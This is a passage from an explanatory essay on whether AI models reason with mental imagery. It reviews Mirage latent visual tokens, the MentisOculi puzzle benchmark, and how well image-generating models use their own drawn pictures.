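Other researchers try to make models use images as they reason. A unified model that draws a sketch and then takes it as input is using an image the way a person uses a sketch on paper. This doesn't show which format the model uses internally, just as needing paper doesn't show whether a person has mental pictures.

Mirage, a method from Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Mental Imagery*, avoids drawing. The model writes a special token when it starts a visual step. For the next few steps, it feeds its own hidden states back in as input instead of turning them into words. These *latent visual tokens* never become pixels. Training has two main stages:

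1. The researchers make a helper image, such as a maze with the correct path marked by red arrows, and average its vectors into a few. The model learns to produce hidden states close to these averages, along with the text around them.
2. They drop the requirement to match the image and train only on the text, so the latent tokens can change in whatever way improves it.

When planning routes through mazes without written reasoning, the model was right 76% of the time with Mirage and 72% with ordinary training on the answers. With written reasoning, the scores were 58% and 47%. Mirage helped in both cases, but the model did best when it didn't write out its reasoning.

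These gains don't show that the latent tokens form an image. Averaging discards much of the information about where things were, and the second stage doesn't require the tokens to resemble a picture. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) also criticises the averaging for diluting distinctive details. The extra tokens may help simply by giving the model more computation steps.

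In *MentisOculi*, Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly with a parking puzzle, in which the model has to move other cars so that a red one can leave. The cars stand at odd angles, which makes the puzzle hard to describe as a simple grid. They trained models with Mirage and with a similar method called Latent Sketchpad, then trained the same models on the same puzzles using only text. Out of 150 test puzzles, Mirage solved 85 with latent tokens and 88 without, and Latent Sketchpad solved 50 with them and 63 without. The versions with latent tokens had received more training and seen pictures of the intermediate steps.

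The parking puzzle is one of five in MentisOculi, each with five levels that require progressively more steps. An earlier benchmark, Hyperphantasia (Sepehri and colleagues, 2025), also tests whether models can visualise things. Zeller and colleagues cite it for the view that this ability is fragile, but object that many of its tasks take only one step.

Producing visible pictures didn't reliably help either. The image-generating versions of Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 often did worse than the versions that wrote only text, much as o3 did on the letter task. Their pictures contained mistakes, such as cars that appeared or vanished, and the mistakes accumulated from step to step.

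Zeller and colleagues replaced the models' pictures with correct ones to test whether bad drawing was the whole problem. Both image-generating Gemini models then did far better than the text-only versions in a puzzle about choosing pieces that fill a shape. In two puzzles about folding, they only caught up with the text-only versions, and in other puzzles they still didn't reliably beat chance. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL, which can't generate images, gained more from correct pictures than the models that can, so being able to produce an image evidently doesn't make a model good at using one.

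The models could plan the moves when they got the parking puzzle as text listing each car's position, size and direction. Given this text, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well as people who saw the picture. This fits Dan's results with floor coordinates and suggests that the main difficulty is working from the picture.

Zeller and colleagues also compared the moves in the models' pictures with the moves in their written answers. Even at the easiest level, about half of the puzzles that a model solved were solved only in pictures or only in writing. If both methods relied on the same internal picture, they should usually succeed on the same puzzles. Chance could explain some of the disagreement, but Gemini 3, the stronger model, showed more of it than Gemini 2.5.
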